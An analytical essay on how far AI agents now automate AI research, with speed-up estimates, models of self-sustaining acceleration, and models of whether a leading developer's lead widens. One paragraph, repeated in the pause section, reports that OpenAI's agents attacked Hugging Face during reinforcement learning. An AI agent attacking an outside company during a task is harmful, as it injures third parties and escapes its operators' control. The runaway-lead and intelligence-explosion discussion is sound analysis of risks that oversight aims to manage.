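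By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less total time than the human staff worked. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent may spend hours watching a training run or repeating a failed fix. If an hour of agent time were worth a tenth of an hour of a researcher's time, 3.1 agent-workdays would add 31% to OpenAI's research labour, or 155% if it were worth half an hour.

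OpenAI also used an AI classifier to check whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Some interventions may have been a single sentence, but someone had to notice that the agent needed help. The analysis leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and these may include some of the more open-ended research.

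Agents have taken over a lot of technical support at OpenAI. Several teams have held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. But high-level planning still accounts for a tiny fraction of the text that agents produce. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, as Amdahl's law would predict.

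OpenAI's researchers who run experiments each ran more of them in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot over that time, so AI may explain only part of the increase. Heavy use of agents doesn't guarantee fast progress. That summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

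### How large is the speed-up?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collected the available estimates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In a survey that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview in April, its staff estimated their own productivity gain at roughly four times. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in results published in May. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a larger increase in code output, with the company's engineers merging about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

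Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People may misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI, and a 2025 trial with experienced open-source developers found that AI made them less productive. Today's models are much better than the ones in that trial, so the trial is weak evidence of the current speed-up. But it shows why measured and self-reported gains shouldn't go in the same column.

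Even a true fourfold gain for engineers wouldn't make research go four times faster, because they would still have to share the computing power that experiments need. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and the estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

Economists use a rule of thumb that if a company divides its budget sensibly, a 1% increase in one input raises output by about 1% multiplied by that input's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models. If the share stays at a third, labour that is four times as productive makes research 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, times as productive. The 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey becomes 1.1 to 1.3 times. These numbers are rough, since the rule works best for small changes and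 the cost share dates from 2024.

### Could the speed-up sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if developers stopped adding staff and chips. Better models speed up research, which produces better models, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

r × e × c > 1.

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, e is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c is the number of points a developer gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. Efficiency doubles when a developer can reach the same capability with half the computing power.

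They estimate that c is about 6.5 and that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes r about 1. The condition then holds if e is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the condition to hold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Tripling efficiency over a year adds about 7 points of capability. Until now, developers have tripled their research effort mostly by hiring people and buying chips. The acceleration would sustain itself only if those 7 points tripled research effort on their own.

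The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If their productivity has since risen fourfold, the gain is 9% per point. At that rate, 7 points would multiply research effort by 1.9 instead of three. The 1.6 figure for research as a whole implies a gain of only 3% per point.

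The 15% threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold each year when every part of the training process is counted. That would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to around 7%, which a gain of 9% would exceed but a gain of 3% would not. The average since early 2025 could also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, the gain would be 19% per point, above the original threshold.

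A second calculation uses spending instead of surveys. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one extra point is worth the same as a 15 to 30% increase in computing power for running AI researchers. Under the cost-share rule, a developer would then have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold. No developer publishes that share. OpenAI says the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, but that could mean a rise from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.01% to 1%.

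Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger. That is the most likely reading of the numbers above, since even a true fourfold gain falls short of the 15% threshold. It could be wrong if efficiency is improving much faster than threefold a year, or if most of the gain came recently. Stronger feedback could turn a gap in research skill into a growing lead.

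### What MiniMax claims

In March 2026, MiniMax described how its reinforcement-learning team used M2.7 as an agent. A researcher discusses an experimental idea with the agent, which reviews the literature, prepares the data, launches and monitors the run, reads the logs, fixes bugs and analyses the results. People make the critical decisions. MiniMax says M2.7 can handle 30 to 50% of this workflow but doesn't explain how it arrived at the figure.

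News outlets reported the scope of the claim differently. CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026) limits it to "certain research and development scenarios", while The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* applies it to the entire workflow. MiniMax's own example covers one team's routine, so it isn't evidence about the whole company.

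If the percentages refer to working time, Amdahl's law limits the team's speed-up. If M2.7 did 30% of the work instantly, the team would work 1.4 times as fast, and if it did 50%, twice as fast. The real gain must be lower, because the agent takes time and people have to check its work.

MiniMax also let M2.7 improve a harness by itself for more than 100 rounds. In each round, the model studied failed attempts, changed the code, reran the tests and decided whether to keep the change. It found better settings for how a model chooses words, wrote more specific instructions, and added a check for agents stuck in loops. MiniMax reports a 30% improvement on its internal tests. This is useful research engineering, but M2.7 changed only the harness, not the model's weights. Repeated tuning against the same tests may also have inflated the score.

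Small improvements of this kind may run out. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, kernels already run at 50% efficiency, so perfecting them would only double their speed. A follower whose model excels at writing kernels could therefore get a one-off gain but no lasting increase in its pace of research.

### Why the figures can't be compared

| Developer | Date (2026) | Figure | What it measures |
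|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August | 26% | share of AI research and development that Claude leads, as rated by Claude |
| OpenAI | mid-August | 3.1 | agent running time divided by human working time |
| MiniMax | March | 30–50% | share of one team's workflow that M2.7 can handle |

MiniMax's percentage probably includes work that Anthropic would put at AL3 or lower. Anthropic's index also covers its whole research operation, including tasks that AI does badly, while MiniMax's figure covers one team that it picked as an example. If the percentages were directly comparable, MiniMax in March would have been far ahead of Anthropic in February, when Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's work. That is hard to believe, since M2.7 trailed Claude Opus 4.6 even on the machine-learning contests that MiniMax chose to report.

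Developers also decide what to publish. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may not reflect how much work companies automate, so benchmarks alone can't make up for what companies don't publish.

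Even if leaders and followers measured speed-up the same way, a follower's speed-up would depend on more than its own model. Its engineers may use a leader's model, as Anthropic says engineers at Alibaba and SenseTime have. The speed-up also depends on how many chips the company has. If an agent can prepare ten experiments a day but the company has enough chips to run only two, most of the agent's extra speed is wasted. A follower with few chips might therefore gain less than a leader would from the same model.

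Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure the benefit of a more capable model. A developer could give some teams its newest model and others an older one, with the same number of chips, and compare how much each group improves training over a few months. Running the trial with a follower's model and a frontier model would show how much research speed a company loses by relying on the follower's. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would at least show whether a company is short of the kind of labour that AI can supply.

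## When would a gap in research skill let a leader widen its lead?

A leader can pull further ahead even if its followers lag no further in research engineering than in other skills. If the frontier gains 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, close to its recent pace, a follower that trails by four months is 5 points behind. If AI tripled everyone's pace to 45 points a year and the follower still trailed by four months, it would be 15 points behind.

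Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate in which 6.5 points are equivalent to about 2.7 times as much computing power for training. By that estimate, a 5-point lead is equivalent to having 2.2 times the follower's computing power, and a 15-point lead to having ten times as much.

Something similar has already happened. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. In Epoch's table, DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, scored about the same as the original GPT-4 from March 2023. That put it nearly 14 months behind, but only 1.8 points below the best model at the time. In November 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was less than seven months behind, but 5.3 points below the best model. The lag had roughly halved while the gap in scores had roughly tripled, though these ratios are imprecise because the older scores have wide margins of error (DeepSeek-V2's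 runs from 116 to 129).

For the lag to stay constant, the follower has to speed up as much as the leader. If the leader sped up to 45 points a year while the follower stayed at 15, a 5-point gap would become 35 points after one year. The follower would then need 28 months at its own pace to reach the leader's level at that point. Most analysts publish the backward-looking lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's level, which would be only about nine months.

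Whether a faster frontier widens the gap also depends on why followers lag. If new ideas take four months to reach them, the gap in points grows as the frontier speeds up. If they get the ideas at once but have fewer chips, the gap in points might stay the same while the lag in months shrinks. When the frontier gains 45 points a year, a 5-point gap is a lag of only 1.3 months.

Few forecasters expected such a large acceleration soon. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 METR survey about the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. Experts gave a median 20% chance that this growth would speed up threefold by 2029, and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave 8%. Both groups made their forecasts before most of the growth in agent use at OpenAI and Anthropic.

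### A simple model of the lead

The model below is an illustration, and most of its numbers are guesses. It treats the gap between a leader and a follower as the result of some forces that widen it and one that narrows it:

dG/dt = c + f(G + d) − kG.

G is the capability gap in index points, and dG/dt is how fast it grows, in points per year. The constant c stands for the leader's other advantages, such as more chips and staff, and d is the follower's deficit in research skill beyond the general gap. The feedback from AI to research has strength f, so the leader gains f more points a year for each point by which its models are better at research. Gains spread to the follower at rate k through copying, distillation and hiring.

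Suppose c is 6.8 points a year, f is 0.15, k is 1 and d is zero. If the gap is 8 points, the leader's other advantages add 6.8 points a year and feedback adds 1.2, while spread removes 8. The gap therefore stays at 8 points, which was Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models in early 2026. In general, if k is larger than f, the gap settles at

(c + fd)/(k − f).

If f is at least k, the gap grows without limit. The table uses the same c and k with different strengths of feedback, and every case starts with a gap of 8 points. A d of 5 points corresponds to an excess lag of four months at today's pace, about what METR's early tests implied for DeepSeek R1.

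| Feedback f | Settled gap, d = 0 | Settled gap, d = 5 | After two years, d = 0 | After two years, d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 8.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| 0.5 | 13.6 | 18.6 | 11.5 | 14.7 |
| 0.75 | 27.2 | 42.2 | 15.6 | 21.5 |
| 1.2 | no limit | no limit | 28.7 | 43.4 |

The lead stops growing only if spread (k) exceeds feedback (f), regardless of the skill gap (d). The skill gap does affect how large the lead is when it settles. With weak feedback, a 5-point deficit in research skill adds less than one point to the settled lead, but with f at 0.75 it adds 15. An excess lag that hardly matters now could therefore matter a lot later if feedback strengthens.

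It could also take years to find out whether a lead will eventually settle. With f at 0.75, the gap takes 2.8 years to move halfway to its final level, so after two years it might look much like a gap that will keep widening.

Better algorithms add about 7 points of capability a year, and the survey evidence implies that each extra point makes research 3 to 9% more productive. Multiplying these gives a rough estimate of 0.2 to 0.6 for today's f. The true figure could be lower, because followers' engineers can often use a leader's public models instead of their own. There is no comparable estimate of k.

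The model leaves out several things that could change its conclusion, including the research skill that copying takes. A follower whose models are poor research engineers may be slower to reproduce a leader's methods, so a larger d could mean a smaller k. If f were 0.75 and the skill gap reduced k from 1 to 0.7, the lead would keep growing instead of settling.

A developer with better models may also earn more and buy more chips, so c would grow along with the gap. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop in one of their models, but they note that investors, rather than customers, fund most of AI companies' spending. A follower with patient investors can therefore keep buying chips even if it sells little.

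The available trends don't show clearly whether the gap is growing. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year on Epoch's index and Moonshot 13.8, which would widen the gap by about 11 points a year. Excluding one model, Mythos Preview, reduced Anthropic's gain to 18.1 points a year and the widening to about 4. Using the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027. That now looks unlikely, since Anthropic led Moonshot by 18 points on that index at the end of November.

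### Do the gains stay with one developer?

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began debating whether an AI that improved itself could leave everyone else behind. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction of a "fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours. In the model's terms, he expected f to become so much larger than k that nothing could spread in time. Hanson expected progress to stay distributed among many projects, with none far ahead of the rest of the world.

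So far, AI progress looks more like Hanson's picture. Several companies have models near the frontier, and followers reach a given level within months of the leader. But Yudkowsky was describing a later stage, when an AI system does most of the work of improving itself. The current lags therefore aren't a fair test of his claim.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a more modest version of the argument. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes his view that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can help make smarter ones. This would take stronger feedback than the evidence shows today, but it wouldn't have to happen within weeks.

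A leader might pull away even if it shared every discovery. Suppose one large developer innovates faster than several small ones with the same total resources, because the small ones repeat one another's experiments. The large developer could then give away each discovery and still grow fastest. But researchers inside one company also duplicate work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this duplication with an exponent λ on research effort. If λ is 0.5, a developer with four times the effort makes progress only twice as fast.

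In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom connected the size of a frontrunner's lead to how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this transition took days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before a second one started. If it took many years, several projects could go through it at once. A six-month lag would be decisive in a three-month transition, but in a five-year transition the follower would start when the leader was a tenth of the way through.

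### Can software progress feed itself?

A leader is unlikely to pull far ahead within months by making better hardware, because building chip factories takes years. It could do so through software if AI could do all the research itself. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives the example of one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI systems become twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers.

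Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the intervals shrink from 2 months to 1.5 and then to just over 1. In theory, the number of researchers would then become infinite after eight months, though physical limits would stop the growth long before that.

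We can add to the example a follower that starts four months after the leader, has the same abilities and learns nothing from the leader. In the explosive case, after seven and a half months the leader has doubled its efficiency nine times and the follower twice, so the leader is running 512 AI researchers and the follower four. In the fizzling case, both are running 16 after two years. The follower's delay is the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes entirely from the returns to research.

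Eth and Davidson measure these returns with a number r, which is how many times software doubles in capability each time the total amount of research doubles. Each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. Their evidence comes from research in several fields. The central estimate is 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess it is 0.8, and for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem it is 3.5. They guess that r for AI software is currently between 1 and 4, partly because those estimates leave out some improvements in what AI can do.

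But researchers achieved those gains while their computing power was growing fast. Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, which is consistent with progress either slowing down or accelerating rapidly.

Even if progress fizzled, the leader could gain a large lead for a while. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took one month, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. When a follower started six months late, the leader's software would already be more than eight times as productive as the follower's. The gap would then slowly close.

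Training time might slow an explosion, because the most powerful models take months to train and each generation must be trained before it can help build the next. Forethought suggests that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to train models faster. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a developer could finish training in a third of the time and still use the equivalent of ten times as much computing power. Any remaining wait between generations would give followers a chance to copy the latest generation.

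Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of training than others, which could produce growth spurts instead of continuous acceleration. If training had two parts that each used half the computing power, and AI could improve only one, it could at most halve the total computing power needed. A leader with much better research models would gain quickly, then stall on the other part while followers caught up.

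A leader could also gain a runaway lead in some skills but not others. A model might become extremely good at optimising software without getting much better at work that is hard to score. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration across all skills. A follower could then be far behind in mathematics and coding while staying close in messier work.

### Would a shortage of chips stop a runaway lead?

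AI researchers can have as many ideas as they like, but someone has to test them, and experiments use chips. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu combine research computing power K and research labour L into a single measure of research effort,

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here γ sets the relative importance of computing power. If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If σ is below 1, research effort can rise only to a limit without more computing power. The table uses γ = 0.5 and shows how much research effort increases when AI multiplies research labour but computing power stays the same.

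| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | 35 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 0 | no increase | no increase |

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are probably good substitutes.

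The result depended on the measure of computing power. Counting all research computing gave a σ of 2.58, which would allow a software explosion. Counting only how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models gave a σ of about zero. Frontier models had grown so fast that each full-size experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even though computing power became cheaper.

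Neither estimate deserves much weight. Both rest on 27 yearly observations from four companies, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That assumption is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's estimated 90% share for experiments in 2024. The error could badly distort the second estimate if the true ratio changed, but it wouldn't matter much if the ratio stayed constant.

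A different calculation suggests that chips are a serious bottleneck. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research input, and r, the growth in research output divided by the growth in all inputs, is just below 1. If AI can multiply only the remaining third of the input, the effective r falls to about 0.3, and progress would fizzle out quickly.

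Labs can partly avoid the bottleneck by running smaller experiments, though these can't replace every full-size run. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Better research models might also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop failing runs sooner and choose more informative tests. Followers whose models are weaker at this research engineering would waste more of their computing power.

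A shortage of chips wouldn't necessarily help followers, either. It would weaken the feedback f, because better research models would add less to the pace of research. But it would also increase c by making the leader's larger stock of chips more valuable. Research skill would then be unlikely to make the lead keep growing, but the lead could still be large and long-lasting. The follower couldn't get around the shortage by using more AI labour, since AI researchers need chips too.

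Amdahl's law implies another bottleneck, the tasks that AI can't do, and here a skill gap matters directly. Suppose people still have to do 10% of the research at a leader and 20% at a follower. If AI does the rest twice as fast as people, the leader's research goes 1.8 times as fast as it would without AI, and the follower's 1.7 times. If AI does the rest 100 times as fast, the leader's goes 9.2 times as fast and the follower's 4.8 times. So the same difference in skill makes the leader's research 9% faster than the follower's at first, and almost twice as fast once AI has sped up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also assumes that better technology reduces the share of tasks only people can do, but it doesn't model the computing needed for experiments.

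### How quickly does catching up get cheaper?

Better algorithms help followers because matching what the leader has already achieved takes less computing power every month. Most estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect put the yearly efficiency gain at three to ten times.

The table shows how long a follower would need to match the leader's current model if it had a tenth of the leader's computing power for training but learned about new algorithms immediately. In the last column, the follower's computing power also grows fourfold a year, which is at the low end of the historical trend for AI training.

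| Yearly gain in efficiency | With fixed computing power | With computing power growing fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 68 months | 15 months |
| 2.5 times | 30 months | 12 months |
| 3 times | 25 months | 11 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 7.5 months |

If the leader's computing power grows just as fast, the last column also shows the follower's lag, which stays constant. Actual lags of about four to eight months would be consistent with this if followers had less than a tenfold disadvantage, or if distillation gave them a boost.

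The top two rows come from a finding that could be bad news for followers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining efficiency has improved 2.5-fold a year for models at the frontier's scale but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some new algorithms work well only with a lot of computing power. As an extreme example, they consider a formula in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

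where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computing power. With A at 10, a leader with 10 units of computing power reaches 100, and a follower with one unit reaches only 1. Their knowledge is identical, but a tenfold difference in computing power has become a hundredfold difference in capability. Publishing the algorithm wouldn't help the follower until it had more chips, so rules such as the US restrictions of 19 November could slow the spread of gains even if researchers shared everything.

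The same formula would also limit the leader. Once A is higher than T, better algorithms bring no further gains until the leader gets more computing power. Even if its AI discovered excellent algorithms quickly, the leader might have to wait for new data centres before it could use them.

These estimates describe the cost of reaching a fixed level. If that cost keeps falling, followers will eventually match today's models, but they may not catch up with the frontier. If the leader's progress speeds up and its new algorithms stay secret, followers could reach each old level sooner than before and still fall further behind.

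### What a pause does to a lead

A leader can also lose ground by stopping. At 15 points a year, the frontier gains about 0.6 points in two weeks, the length of OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack. A two-week halt in all progress would have reduced an 8-point lead by less than a tenth, and OpenAI paused only part of its work. A complete halt of three months would reduce the lead by 3.8 points, or nearly half.

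A pause would set a leader back further if AI research sped up. At 45 points a year, two weeks of progress is 1.7 points. A leader that had to choose between safety and its lead would therefore lose the most ground by pausing when a pause might be most useful.

In the model of the lead, a pause has no permanent effect if gains spread faster than feedback builds them up. With k at 1, the leader regains half of the lost ground in about ten months if f is 0.15 and in almost three years if f is 0.75. If f is 1.2, the leader still pulls away after the pause, but the lost ground grows by about 22% a year. At that rate, a loss of 3.8 points would leave its lead about 10 points smaller after five years than without the pause.

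One company's pause doesn't necessarily reduce the frontier's lead over followers. If OpenAI stops and Anthropic keeps going, OpenAI's lead shrinks, but followers are no closer to Anthropic. A pause by all the leading developers would narrow the gap, as long as followers didn't stop too. Followers that depend on distillation might slow once there were no stronger models to learn from.

Forethought proposes that companies agree not to let AI speed up software progress beyond some limit, such as five times its recent pace, without proper safeguards. Such a limit would weaken the feedback loop behind a runaway lead. Developers would accept it more readily if they could verify that no rival was secretly exceeding it, since a rival that did could quickly get far ahead.

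Unlike pausing research, delaying a release lets the leader's own researchers keep using the finished model. The leader's real lead may continue to grow while its public lead looks smaller.
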